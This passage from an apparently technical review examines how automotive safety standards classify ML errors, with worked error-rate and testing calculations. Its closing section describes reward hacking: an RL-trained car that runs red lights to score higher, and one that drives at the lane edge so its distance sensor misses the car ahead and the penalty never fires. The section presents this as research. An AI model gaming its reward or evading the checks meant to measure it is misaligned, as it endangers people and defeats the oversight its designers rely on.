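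Whether a wrong output counts as a fault also matters before an accident, because engineers verify a detector against its specified requirements. If the specification is incomplete, a detector can meet every requirement and still fail when it encounters a wheelchair user. Engineers who look for a fault in that detector will find that it conforms to its specification.

ISO 21448 was written with this situation in mind. The 2021 draft defines an insufficiency of specification as a specification, "possibly incomplete", that leads to hazardous behaviour in combination with one or more triggering conditions. According to a note, the insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given time. Engineers can therefore treat a missing specification as a defect to look for and record, though the definition does not help them find what is missing.

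One of the draft's examples is a car that does not keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. Salay and colleagues attributed the same behaviour to a fault in the reward function. The draft therefore gives their example a second possible classification, which was not available to them in 2017.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 joins the two standards

ISO/PAS 8800 makes the choice between fault and insufficiency less important by starting from the wrong output. Its central term is "AI error". It addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour that results from insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements. The specification sorts root causes into classes and sets out a causal chain from root cause to AI error to vehicle behaviour. Engineers can follow the chain forwards from a root cause or backwards from a failed test. ISO derives both the safety requirements on the AI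 system and the risk-reduction measures from this causal model.

In this kind of analysis, as Skoglund and colleagues describe it, engineers first estimate how much danger a failed test implies. They then look for the cause in the safety requirements, the datasets or the design of the model, and change whichever is responsible. For the pedestrian at night, they might add a requirement for night-time images, collect the images or choose a different type of network. They can do all of this without deciding whether the gap was a fault.

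The distinction between a fault and a wrong output from a correctly built model still matters for deciding which rules apply. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, lists the specification's main requirements. A developer must fulfil ISO 26262 to argue that the risk from random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults" is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the rest.

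The boundary between the two now depends on the word "classic". The term fits systematic faults in what Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, calls the "execution platform" (the computer and software that run the model), which he leaves for others to address. The labelling bug is harder to classify because it is an ordinary programming mistake that affects only what the model learns. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on confidence in the software tools that developers use to build models and another on the safety analysis of datasets, so an engineer could reasonably deal with the bug under either.

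Skoglund and colleagues choose the applicable standard by component. The AI model, such as a trained network with its weights, falls under ISO/PAS 8800. A component that only prepares the input, such as one that resizes images, falls under ISO 26262 even if it belongs to the same AI system. Dividing by component is easier to apply than dividing by kind of cause, but the two divisions don't always match, because a flipped bit in the network's weights is a random hardware fault inside an AI model.

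ISO/PAS 8800 also differs from ISO 26262 in what developers have to deliver. ISO considers it impossible to write detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk for every use of AI. Developers instead have to write an assurance argument for their own project, a structured case with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They therefore have to justify how many errors their model may make, because ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set a limit.

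### A stop-sign detector

Hawkins works through one round of this process for a self-driving car that finds traffic signs with a camera. The AI system prepares each video frame, draws a box around every object that might be a sign and classifies what is in each box. Other components track the signs over many frames and decide when to brake. Hawkins considers only errors caused by functional insufficiencies.

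A stop sign avoids much of the trouble with "pedestrian", because British regulations define what one looks like. The safety requirements are statistical all the same. They start from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which a safety analysis of the whole vehicle has to supply. From this number, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance, Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

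1. The detector finds stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
2. Where there is no stop sign, the detector must not report one, "with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably limits false detections to fewer than one frame in a hundred.
3. The detector places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

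A car travelling at a steady 50 km/h, with a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, records about 170 frames over 80 metres, and the requirements allow the detector to miss the sign in 8 of them. A single missed frame is therefore a wrong output that meets the specification, and it would be odd to call it a fault. If the detector found the sign in only 90 per cent of frames, it would violate the requirement, and engineers would have something to investigate.

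The first requirement is also an average, like any error rate, so a detector that detects 19 of 20 signs in every frame but never detects the other one can still meet it. Whether the second requirement is strict enough depends on how the rest of the system uses the detections. At 30 frames a second, an error in 1 per cent of frames produces a phantom stop sign about every 3 seconds, and a car that braked for each one would be undrivable.

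Developers cannot train a model directly on metres and miles, so Hawkins translates the three requirements into one score, mean average precision. The score combines the share of reported signs that are real, the share of real signs that the detector reports, and how well the predicted boxes fit the true ones. Developers measure the fit by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The model must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 and maintain it across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscured signs and damaged signs.

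This translation is weak. In a combined score, accurate boxes can offset missed signs, and a score of 0.90 does not obviously imply detection in 95 per cent of frames. Hawkins recognises that the threshold must be justified by calculating real distances from the video images, but gives no results. If the threshold were too low, the model would pass its tests and the car would still miss too many signs. Under ISO 21448, that is an insufficiency of specification.

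Checking the data against its requirements reveals some gaps, as in Radlak and colleagues' scheme. One requirement is for images of every feasible combination of the listed conditions. The dataset had too few images with heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones. Another requirement is for signs found on British roads. The roughly 52,000 images came from Germany, so someone had to remove the signs that do not apply in Britain.

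Even so, some gaps remain. The listed conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the images contain 43 classes of sign, so one image of each class in each combination would take more than 74,000 images. Many combinations may be unrealistic, but 52,000 images still seem unlikely to cover the rest evenly. Also, German signs mostly appear on the right of the picture because Germans drive on the right, whereas British signs mostly appear on the left. None of the data requirements mentions the side of the road, so if a detector did worse on the left for this reason, the gap in its data would violate no explicit requirement.

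In the verification stage, the selected model keeps its score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5, with haze standing in for fog, but falls short at higher levels. Hawkins suggests that the developers might then add measures or renegotiate the requirements, for example so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog. If they choose the restriction, a model that violated its requirements will conform to them without any change to its parameters. The car may well be safer because it no longer drives in thick fog, but whether the model is judged to have a fault can depend on the requirements as much as on the model.

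### A battery whose charge has a true value

The battery model that Skoglund and colleagues studied has a simpler task. In a laboratory, engineers can measure the current flowing in and out of a battery, so they can compare every estimate of the remaining charge with a true value that does not depend on anyone's judgement.

Skoglund and colleagues tested how a model of this kind reacts to damaged input. They took a ready-made recurrent neural network, a type of network for sequences, that estimates the charge from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. It was trained on only six discharge cycles of one type of lithium-ion cell. In each test, they fixed a single bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge and measured how far the estimates moved. They tested both values for bits 3 to 64 of each of the three 64-bit inputs, a total of 372 faults.

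Faults in the voltage reading caused the largest deviations in the estimates, followed by current and then temperature. Faults in the last bits of a number had hardly any effect, since those bits change its value very little. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the voltage or current data, yet the temperature faults changed the estimates least. Temperature evidently has little influence on the network's estimates, which could not be determined from the input data alone.

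Some faults stayed dormant for much of the discharge. With bit 11 of the voltage fixed at 1, the estimates hardly changed until the charge fell below about 44 per cent. This is because the inputs are scaled between 0 and 1, and bit 11 is already 1 for any value from 0.5 upwards. Once the voltage input drops below 0.5, the fault takes effect, and 0.4, for example, becomes 1.6.

These are random hardware faults under any interpretation, so the experiment provides little evidence about the errors of a fault-free model. It could not have measured those errors anyway, because the researchers compared each estimate with the model's own estimate from undamaged data, not with the true charge. If the model's estimates had always been 10 points too high, the deviation without a fault would still have been zero. Comparing the estimates with the measured charge would show both kinds of error, and this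 is possible for a battery.

Comparing an output with the true value shows only whether there is an error. An estimate of 48 per cent for a battery at 50 per cent is an error in ISO's sense, but whether anything is abnormal depends on how much inaccuracy the designers allowed. The same is true of the stop sign, which has a legal definition and an error tolerance of 5 per cent of frames. The pedestrian detector also needs a tolerance, and somebody has to decide what it should detect.

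Before 2024, neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 clearly covered an inaccurate charge estimate from a correctly built battery model. ISO 21448 covers situational awareness derived from complex sensors, which a charge estimator does not provide. On the narrow reading of ISO 26262, such an estimate is not a malfunction. ISO gives a similar example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance, which is outside ISO 21448 but within ISO/PAS 8800.

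### The revisions under way

ISO is revising all three documents. The catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) shows that the vocabulary of ISO 26262, a working draft in March 2026, has since become a draft international standard, which national standards bodies vote on. ISO lists a 12-week ballot on Part 8 from 14 October 2026. The scope of that draft still excludes nominal performance, so the new edition would probably not cover a residual error.

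The revision of ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage. Work began in October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. A study of the working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* began in July 2026. The scope is unchanged from 2022 and still excludes faults covered by ISO 26262.

ISO/PAS 8800 is to become a series of full standards. ISO received the proposal for the first part in March 2026 and registered two parts as projects on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and Part 2 will set general requirements that do not depend on the type of AI. Later parts will add details for machine learning. DIN has also been preparing two technical reports since June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle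 AI safety*.

The scope of the 2024 specification listed output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but the scope of the new series refers only to dangerous behaviour "due to AI errors". If the definitions match the scope, engineers will be able to apply the series when a model misses a pedestrian without first deciding whether the model had a fault. They will still have to decide whether ISO 26262 also applies.

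## Are a model's errors systematic or random?

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 set numerical targets for random hardware faults but control systematic faults through the development process. Whether a model's errors count as systematic or random therefore determines what evidence a developer has to produce. Neither standard requires anyone to estimate how likely software is to fail, as Kaindl and Kramer point out in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020).

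A trained model's errors are hard to classify as systematic or random. Developers normally freeze the model's parameters before release, so it gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, like a program with a bug. But they measure its errors as a rate, like chip failures.

### The numerical targets

IEC 61508 has two sets of targets for its safety integrity levels. If a safety function acts only on rare occasions, such as an emergency shutdown, the level limits the probability that it fails when someone needs it. If the function acts more than about once a year, or all the time, the level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, give these bands:

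| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The targets apply to a complete safety function, from sensor to brake, and engineers have so far divided them among its parts only for random faults. A model therefore needs a share of the target if its errors count as random, but a development process if they count as systematic.

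### How a deterministic model gets an error rate

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the failure probability of a frozen model $f$ as

$$\Pr(\text{wrong output}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model gets input $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\Pr(x)$ is how often that input turns up. The first factor is fixed once training ends, so all the randomness is in the second, which depends on where people drive.

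Suppose a detector misses every pedestrian who wears a dark coat at night but detects everyone else. If 1 in 200 pedestrians fits that description, its miss rate is 0.5 per cent. In a northern city in December, the share might be 1 in 20, and the same detector would miss 5 per cent of pedestrians.

A chip's failure rate also depends on conditions such as temperature, and Kaindl and Kramer suggest that engineers could treat a model's surroundings the same way. This works if the relevant conditions are known. Temperature is a single number that a sensor can measure, but nobody has a complete list of the ways in which streets differ.

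The IEC defines a random hardware failure as one "occurring at a random time, which results from one or more degradation mechanisms". A model's parameters do not degrade, so its errors do not meet this definition. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) concludes that all faults of a medical ML system would be systematic under IEC 61508, because the standard generally classes software faults as systematic. The survey compares biased datasets and fragile models to ordinary software bugs, though it notes that the standard is not explicit about ML.

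*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) takes the opposite view, that ML has both random and systematic errors. It bases this on the statistical distinction between bias, the error from wrong assumptions in the learning algorithm, and variance, the scatter that comes from learning on one sample of data rather than another. But this scatter arises in training. Models trained on different images will make different mistakes, but a frozen model will repeat its mistake each time it sees the same image.

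### How IEC 61508 treats AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and has little on AI. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, report that a table in Part 3 marks "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" as NR (not recommended) for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Part 7 describes this technique as AI that forecasts faults, corrects them or supervises maintenance in another system, so the entry is narrower than the near-ban on ML in serious safety functions that it appears to be. The table gives the same mark to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running.

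Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, conclude that the drafters were worried about control systems that change unpredictably in response to a fault. They therefore read the entry as not applying to a neural network used as the controller, because such a network is not a response to a fault.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, read the same table as a warning about AI that reconfigures itself. They believe that current standards also rule out, or strongly discourage, probabilistic safety requirements and designs with an explicit probability of not meeting their requirements. Freezing the model prevents reconfiguration but does not help with the other two obstacles, because a detector that must find 99 pedestrians in 100 still has a probabilistic requirement.

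IEC is preparing a third edition, with voting on Part 5 scheduled to close on 13 November 2026. In the draft of Part 1, IEC clarifies how the scope treats AI and lists it as a class of software technology. If AI is software, its faults would presumably count as systematic by default. A separate technical report, TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024), gives more detailed advice and describes methods for using AI inside a safety function. A series of technical specifications, TS 22440, covers the same subject and adds details on ML, but its part with worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026.

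### Charging errors to the random-failure budget

Braband and Schäbe start from the way engineers assign a SIL, which is to look at what happens if the control system misbehaves and treat the system as a black box. The required level is therefore the same whether the box contains relays, hand-written code or a neural network, and only the rules for showing that the system meets that level can differ.

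They then argue that most ML models are statistical models, like a straight line fitted to data but far more complicated. Such a model will be wrong with some probability however carefully people build it. IEC's requirement that a system be predictable can then only mean statistically predictable, and the model's failure probability has to count toward the limit on dangerous random failures.

Their worked example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" from one measurement. Measurements of "left" objects follow a normal distribution with mean $m_L$ and standard deviation $\sigma_L$, and the classifier answers "right" whenever a measurement exceeds a threshold $z$. If calling a "left" object "right" is the dangerous mistake, its probability is

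$$\alpha = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z - m_L}{\sigma_L}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The developers do not know $m_L$ and $\sigma_L$ and have to estimate them from a sample. Braband and Schäbe therefore use pessimistic limits for both, each of which has a probability $\gamma$ of not being pessimistic enough. The total charge to the budget is $\alpha + 2\gamma$.

A SIL 1 function may fail on at most 1 demand in 10. Braband and Schäbe divide this 0.1 equally between the hardware and the classifier, and they split the classifier's 0.05 into $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.0125$. The threshold must then be about 1.96 standard deviations above the mean.

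Braband and Schäbe leave SIL 4 as an exercise. The limit there is 0.0001, so if the shares stay the same, $\alpha$ is 0.000025 and the threshold moves to about 4.06 standard deviations. Only one "left" object in 40,000 lies that far out. The result therefore depends on the distribution being normal in a region where the developers have hardly any data. They say that they assume the true distribution is known and that a real project would have to justify this assumption. Nobody can write down the distribution for a pedestrian detector, whose input is millions of pixels.

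There is a precedent for giving a failure rate to equipment that is not broken. IEC has a technical specification for safety-related sensors, TS 62998-1, which covers sensors whose readings vary with their surroundings. Morikawa and Matsubara propose to apply its formula to ML:

$$P > 1 - \frac{L}{D}$$

The probability $P$ that an output is within the safe range must be at least $1 - L/D$, where $L$ is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and $D$ is the number of requests per hour, meaning the times the system relies on the output. SIL 3 permits up to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. At four requests an hour, at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the outputs may be outside the safe range, which is the figure given for SIL 3. A camera-based detector may produce 30 outputs a second, and if each counted as a request, the permitted fraction would be about 10⁻¹². No test could confirm a fraction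 that low, so a developer has to define a request carefully.

### A probability for systematic faults

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues accept that an ML component fails systematically but still want a probabilistic target. Some systematic faults remain in any complex product, but each becomes active only when certain inputs trigger it, and engineers can estimate how often that will happen. Kläs and colleagues think a probabilistic target is especially reasonable for ML, because faults are likely to remain and there are good techniques for estimating how often they become active.

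They defend the target in an assurance case, which ISO/PAS 8800 also requires. Their invented example is a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. It fails dangerously when it misses a sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong. The probability of this must be at most 0.002, and the developers want 99.99 per cent confidence in the evidence.

A miss rate of 0.002 would mean about 200 misses in 100,000 test images of stop signs. To be 99.99 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.002, the developers must see fewer than 149 misses. Kläs and colleagues then add other evidence step by step. The table shows the highest miss rate that the tests may fail to rule out at each step.

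| What the argument takes into account | Labels all correct | 0.1 per cent of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Plus a 0.05 per cent chance of use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Plus a monitor that catches at least 30 per cent of misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Plus a GPS check that catches about half of the out-of-scope uses | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

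The second row is strict because the developers have no tests from outside the intended conditions, such as on French roads, and must assume that the component always fails there. In the right-hand column, they assume just as pessimistically that every wrong label hides a dangerous miss, so one wrong label in a thousand uses up half of the original allowance. With test results alone, the number of misses has to stay below 64 instead of 149.

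This calculation is less misleading than a test score alone, but its inputs are not equally reliable. The miss rate comes from counting, but the chance of out-of-scope use comes partly from experts, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify an expert's estimate at 99.99 per cent confidence. Kläs and colleagues ask only that such estimates be "sufficiently pessimistic", and they had not yet tried the method on a real application.

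### What a rate can hide

The main objection to treating design errors as random is that a failure rate doesn't identify causes. There is often no design mistake behind a random chip failure, but there may well be one behind a model's failure. Suppose the script from the previous section, which loses the labels of pedestrians at night, raises a detector's miss rate from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the detector passes and nobody has a reason to look for the bug. Under the rules for systematic faults, developers would have to remove it.

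Braband and Schäbe themselves illustrate the problem with four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The datasets' summary statistics agree to at least two decimal places, so someone who sees only the statistics cannot tell them apart. A straight line suits one dataset, but another follows a curve, a third has an outlier, and in the fourth a single extreme point determines the slope.

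The objection rules out using a rate as the only evidence, but neither group proposes that. Braband and Schäbe call the analysis of the model the main part of the assessment. They say an assessor has to ask whether the type of model suits the problem, whether the training data are representative and whether the penalty for errors is justified, and they warn of "systematic flaws" if the answers are poor. Only the remaining errors go into the budget for random errors. Kläs and colleagues add a second branch to their assurance case, where the developers argue that they have avoided and removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable. That would require the team with the faulty script to fix it even though the detector already meets its target.

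Relying on process alone is also a problem if developers are expected to resolve every error they identify. Werling and colleagues, whose framework BMW used to develop and gain approval for its first car that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, read ISO 26262 this way, much as Salay and Czarnecki do. They consider this expectation unsuitable for perception, where intensive testing will always turn up some errors.

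### How many hours of testing a target needs

A numerical target is useful only if somebody can show that a model meets it. The simplest evidence is a long period of operation without a dangerous failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than $\lambda$, the developers need a period so long that a system with that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through it:

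$$e^{-\lambda t} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

The least demanding rate in each SIL band gives these test times:

| Level | Highest permitted rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

Braband and Schäbe give test times of 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 300 million hours for SIL 4. Their SIL 4 figure agrees with the table, but their SIL 1 figure is ten times too high and belongs to SIL 2, unless they intended an unstated safety margin. The bands for SIL 1 and SIL 4 are a factor of 1,000 apart, so the test times should be too, but theirs differ by only a factor of 100.

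Their conclusion that such hours are hard to accumulate still holds at the higher levels after the correction. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need 30 days for SIL 1 and about 82 years for SIL 4. A single failure would lengthen these times, because the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7.

Operating hours also count only for the exact software version that ran them. Kaindl and Kramer describe the IEC 61508 annex on estimating failure probabilities from earlier use as applying only to unchanged software. IEC is revising this annex for the third edition. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that this restriction prevents developers from improving a model by retraining it. A carmaker that retrains its detector every few months would have to start counting hours from zero each time.

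Kaindl and Kramer hope to avoid this with generalisation bounds, mathematical upper limits on a model's true error that developers calculate from its performance on the training data and a measure of its complexity. If the limit is too high, they collect more data and train again. But when Kaindl and Kramer wrote, the available bounds for deep networks were orders of magnitude above the measured errors. Bounds that loose can help developers choose between models, but they would be no use for showing a rate of 10⁻⁸.

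### When one miss follows another

All these calculations assume that failures are independent, and for a camera that is plainly wrong. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5 per cent of frames, the rate that Hawkins' stop-sign requirement allows, and the car fails to brake if it misses the pedestrian in ten frames in a row. If the frames are independent, the probability is

$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$$

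or about 1 in 10 trillion. If they are fully dependent, so that a detector that misses the pedestrian once misses every time, the probability is 5 per cent. Both detectors have the same error rate per frame.

Real detectors are somewhere in between, but even modest dependence between frames makes the favourable figure far too optimistic. If a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next 90 per cent likely, the probability of ten in a row is 0.05 × 0.9⁹, or about 2 per cent. Such dependence is likely because, at 30 frames a second, ten frames take a third of a second, during which the pedestrian's coat, the lighting and the background hardly change. A deterministic model that receives nearly the same image will usually give the same answer.

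Dependence also reduces the value of test data. If 20,000 test images come from films of 200 pedestrians, the developers have tested the detector on 200 people, and many of the images add little information.

### An aircraft that looks for no-entry signs

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, faces this problem in an emergency-braking system for aircraft on the ground. The system warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. It can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis. A failure counts as minor because the pilots' own lookout remains the main protection. The safety assessment uses the permitted rate for minor failures to set a target for the ML component, which may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

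Current guidelines for aircraft software deliberately avoid using failure probabilities. Pai expects regulators to require both a level of rigour and a numerical target for ML components. The paper shows how to turn such a target into a requirement for a neural network.

As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines 12 images. The system confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least 6 of them, so 7 misses are enough to lose it. If the network misses the sign in each image independently with probability $p$, then

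$$\Pr(\text{sign lost}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}$$

The formula's result equals the target when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image. The formula then gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the target allows. By this calculation, a network that misses one sign image in ten would be good enough for a component that must miss fewer than one sign in 5,000.

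If the 12 images were fully dependent, the probability of losing the sign would be 0.1, which is 500 times the target. Pai concedes that the images are not independent, since they are successive pictures of one scene and the network is deterministic, but argues that the formula is used only to specify the requirements. To verify them, developers must test the component on realistic, correlated sequences.

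This defence works for the requirement on the whole component, because a test on complete approaches directly measures how often the component loses a sign. It does not work for the requirement on single images, which has the same weakness as Hawkins' requirement for stop signs. A network that misses one sign in ten in all 12 images, and always finds the other nine, still meets the single-image requirement.

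Pai also calculates that developers need at least 26,393 independent test images to estimate the network's error rate to within 0.012. Twelve images from one approach are not independent, so they do not count as twelve toward that total. To show that the component meets its own target, the rule of three (3 divided by the target rate) requires about 15,000 approaches without a lost sign.

### From the whole car to the component

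In the aircraft example, the component's target came from an earlier safety assessment. Werling and colleagues object that no such target is available for self-driving cars. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that developers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for each component. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown, but Werling and colleagues say the standard is vague about how to do it.

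Their own method begins with accident statistics. In one simplified example, human drivers cause 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the automated car has to do better. The developers list hazardous scenarios and give each a share of the permitted risk. For a scenario that comes and goes quickly, they calculate

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_s \cdot p_b \cdot p_c \cdot p_i$$

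where $\lambda_s$ is how often the scenario occurs, $p_b$ is the probability that the car reacts wrongly, $p_c$ is the probability that a collision follows and $p_i$ is the probability that the collision causes the injury in question.

Suppose a car comes across another car stopped half in its lane once every 50 hours ($\lambda_s$ = 0.02). A car that does not react will certainly hit it ($p_c$ = 1), and one such collision in ten is fatal ($p_i$ = 0.1). If this scenario is allowed to cause 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the car may fail to react in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of cases. That is one failure every 100 million hours, which is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. The tables in ISO 26262 assign the same hazard only ASIL B.

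Werling and colleagues estimate that showing such a low probability for the car as a whole would take about 2 million successful trials, or 6 million at 95 per cent confidence. They therefore divide the task among a camera, a radar and a lidar, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect the obstacle. In a smaller example, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, which gives an estimated failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the three together. Showing this by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 stops. The reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues do not expect to be fully true.

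To account for dependence, they use a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities directly influence others. Rain, for example, may affect both the distance at which a sensor detects an obstacle and the distance the car needs to stop. Developers estimate each influence separately, from road data or test-track experiments. They then simulate many randomly drawn scenarios and count the resulting injuries. If the total exceeds the permitted risk, they use a sensitivity analysis to identify which components to improve or measure more precisely, and they adjust the component targets as development continues.

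The method also partly answers the objection that rates hide causes, because developers have to find out what makes a sensor worse. Werling and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data on detection distance. In 100 experiments that changed one factor at a time, the angle of the stopped car seemed to make no difference, but these experiments tested the angle only at low speed. In 96 experiments that covered all combinations of four factors, the angle mattered a good deal when the approaching car was fast.

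Werling and colleagues do not need to decide whether a sensor's misses are random, because inherent variability and lack of knowledge both enter the same probability calculation. They distinguish the two but do not think it is crucial to tell them apart. They leave programming bugs out of the calculation and under the process rules of ISO 26262, because there is no widely accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. The calculation also excludes any scenario the developers have not thought of, and Werling and colleagues know of no method that can guarantee a complete list.

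## Can reward hacking be traced to a fault, and does tracing it prevent harm?

An error rate suits a component trained by reinforcement learning less well than it suits a detector, because reinforcement learning has no list of right answers. Salay and colleagues traced the hazards of such components to faults in the reward function. Their examples were a car that breaks traffic laws to arrive sooner and a car that exploits a weakness in its sensors to avoid a penalty for driving too close.

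Both are driving versions of problems that Amodei, Olah and colleagues had described a year earlier in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), using the example of a robot that cleans offices. In one case, the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. They call this a negative side effect. The designers rewarded the task and left out the vase, which implies that the vase doesn't matter, and the law-breaking car has the same problem. In the other case, the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision. Amodei and colleagues call this reward hacking, and the car that hides from its sensors is an example. Many researchers now use "reward hacking" for any behaviour that scores well in a way the designers did not want, which covers both cars.

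### How the unwanted behaviour comes to score higher

Suppose the first car loses 1 point for every second of its trip, and its route has five red lights with a wait of 12 seconds each. Running all five saves 60 seconds, so the car scores 60 points more than it would by stopping. If the designers notice and add a penalty of 10 points for each red light the car runs, running all five still scores 10 points more. With a penalty of 13 points, stopping scores higher on this route, but running a light with a 40-second wait would still score higher than stopping at it.

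The second car earns 1 point for every 10 metres and loses 5 points for each second in which its distance sensor reads less than 20 metres. The sensor has a narrow beam. When the car drives along the edge of its lane, the beam misses the vehicle in front and the sensor reports an empty road. These are the scores for a minute in dense traffic, with invented numbers:

| Behaviour | Distance covered | Seconds too close | Seconds the sensor registers | Score | Score if the penalty used the true distance |
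|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance | 900 m | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Drives close, mid-lane | 1,200 m | 40 | 40 | −80 | −80 |
| Drives close, at the edge of the lane | 1,140 m | 40 | 0 | 114 | −86 |

Early in training, the car's actions are partly random. On some trips it drifts to the edge of the lane while close to another vehicle, and those trips score well, so training makes the same actions more likely. The car can learn this without representing what a sensor is or what the penalty is for. Amodei and colleagues write that, from the agent's point of view, an exploit like this is "not a bug" but simply a feature of its environment.

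A larger penalty does not help. At 500 points per second, driving close in mid-lane scores −19,880, but driving close at the edge still scores 114 because the sensor records no time spent driving close. A better remedy is to train the car in a simulator, where developers know the exact position of every vehicle and can calculate the penalty from the true distance, as in the last column. On a real road, the reward has to come from some sensor, and every sensor has weaknesses.

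### Who could have seen the fault

Some flaws in reward functions are ordinary programming mistakes, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. Amodei and colleagues cite a buffer overflow, a memory bug that an agent could exploit to give itself an enormous reward. They suggest formal verification and testing for such cases, as would a functional-safety engineer.

The law-breaking car has no such bug, but its designers left the law out of its reward function. A reviewer with a list of everything that matters in driving could notice the omission. Choosing the size of the penalty for breaking the law is harder, as the red-light example shows.

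The sensor exploit is even harder to find by reading. To predict it, someone has to know that the penalty depends on this sensor, that the sensor has a blind region and that the car can steer into it. One person may know about the penalty and a supplier about the blind region, but it may not be clear that the car can steer there until a trained car does.

Amodei and colleagues think it is more useful to look for general causes of bad reward functions than to treat each one as a failure of competence by its designer. One such cause is that an agent may be able to observe its goals only through imperfect sensors. In theory, some reward function based on the agent's observations and actions is always equivalent to the true objective, but it is often far too complicated to use. An investigator can therefore blame a reward function for falling short of an ideal one that no designer could have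 used in practice.

### Eight checks on published reward functions

Many flaws are much easier to find than a sensor exploit, yet researchers publish reward functions that contain them. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They included every such paper they had found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from venues that specialise in driving. They studied ten in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors, and applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a problem, and failing any of the others is a warning. They give counts or clear findings for six of the eight:

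| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless? | 13 of 19 include hints, and none of the 8 of these studied in detail discusses a guarantee |
| Does the reward rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 rank a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Does the reward accept more risk than people would? | All 9 accept more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
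| Does the trained car exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases, one subtle case |
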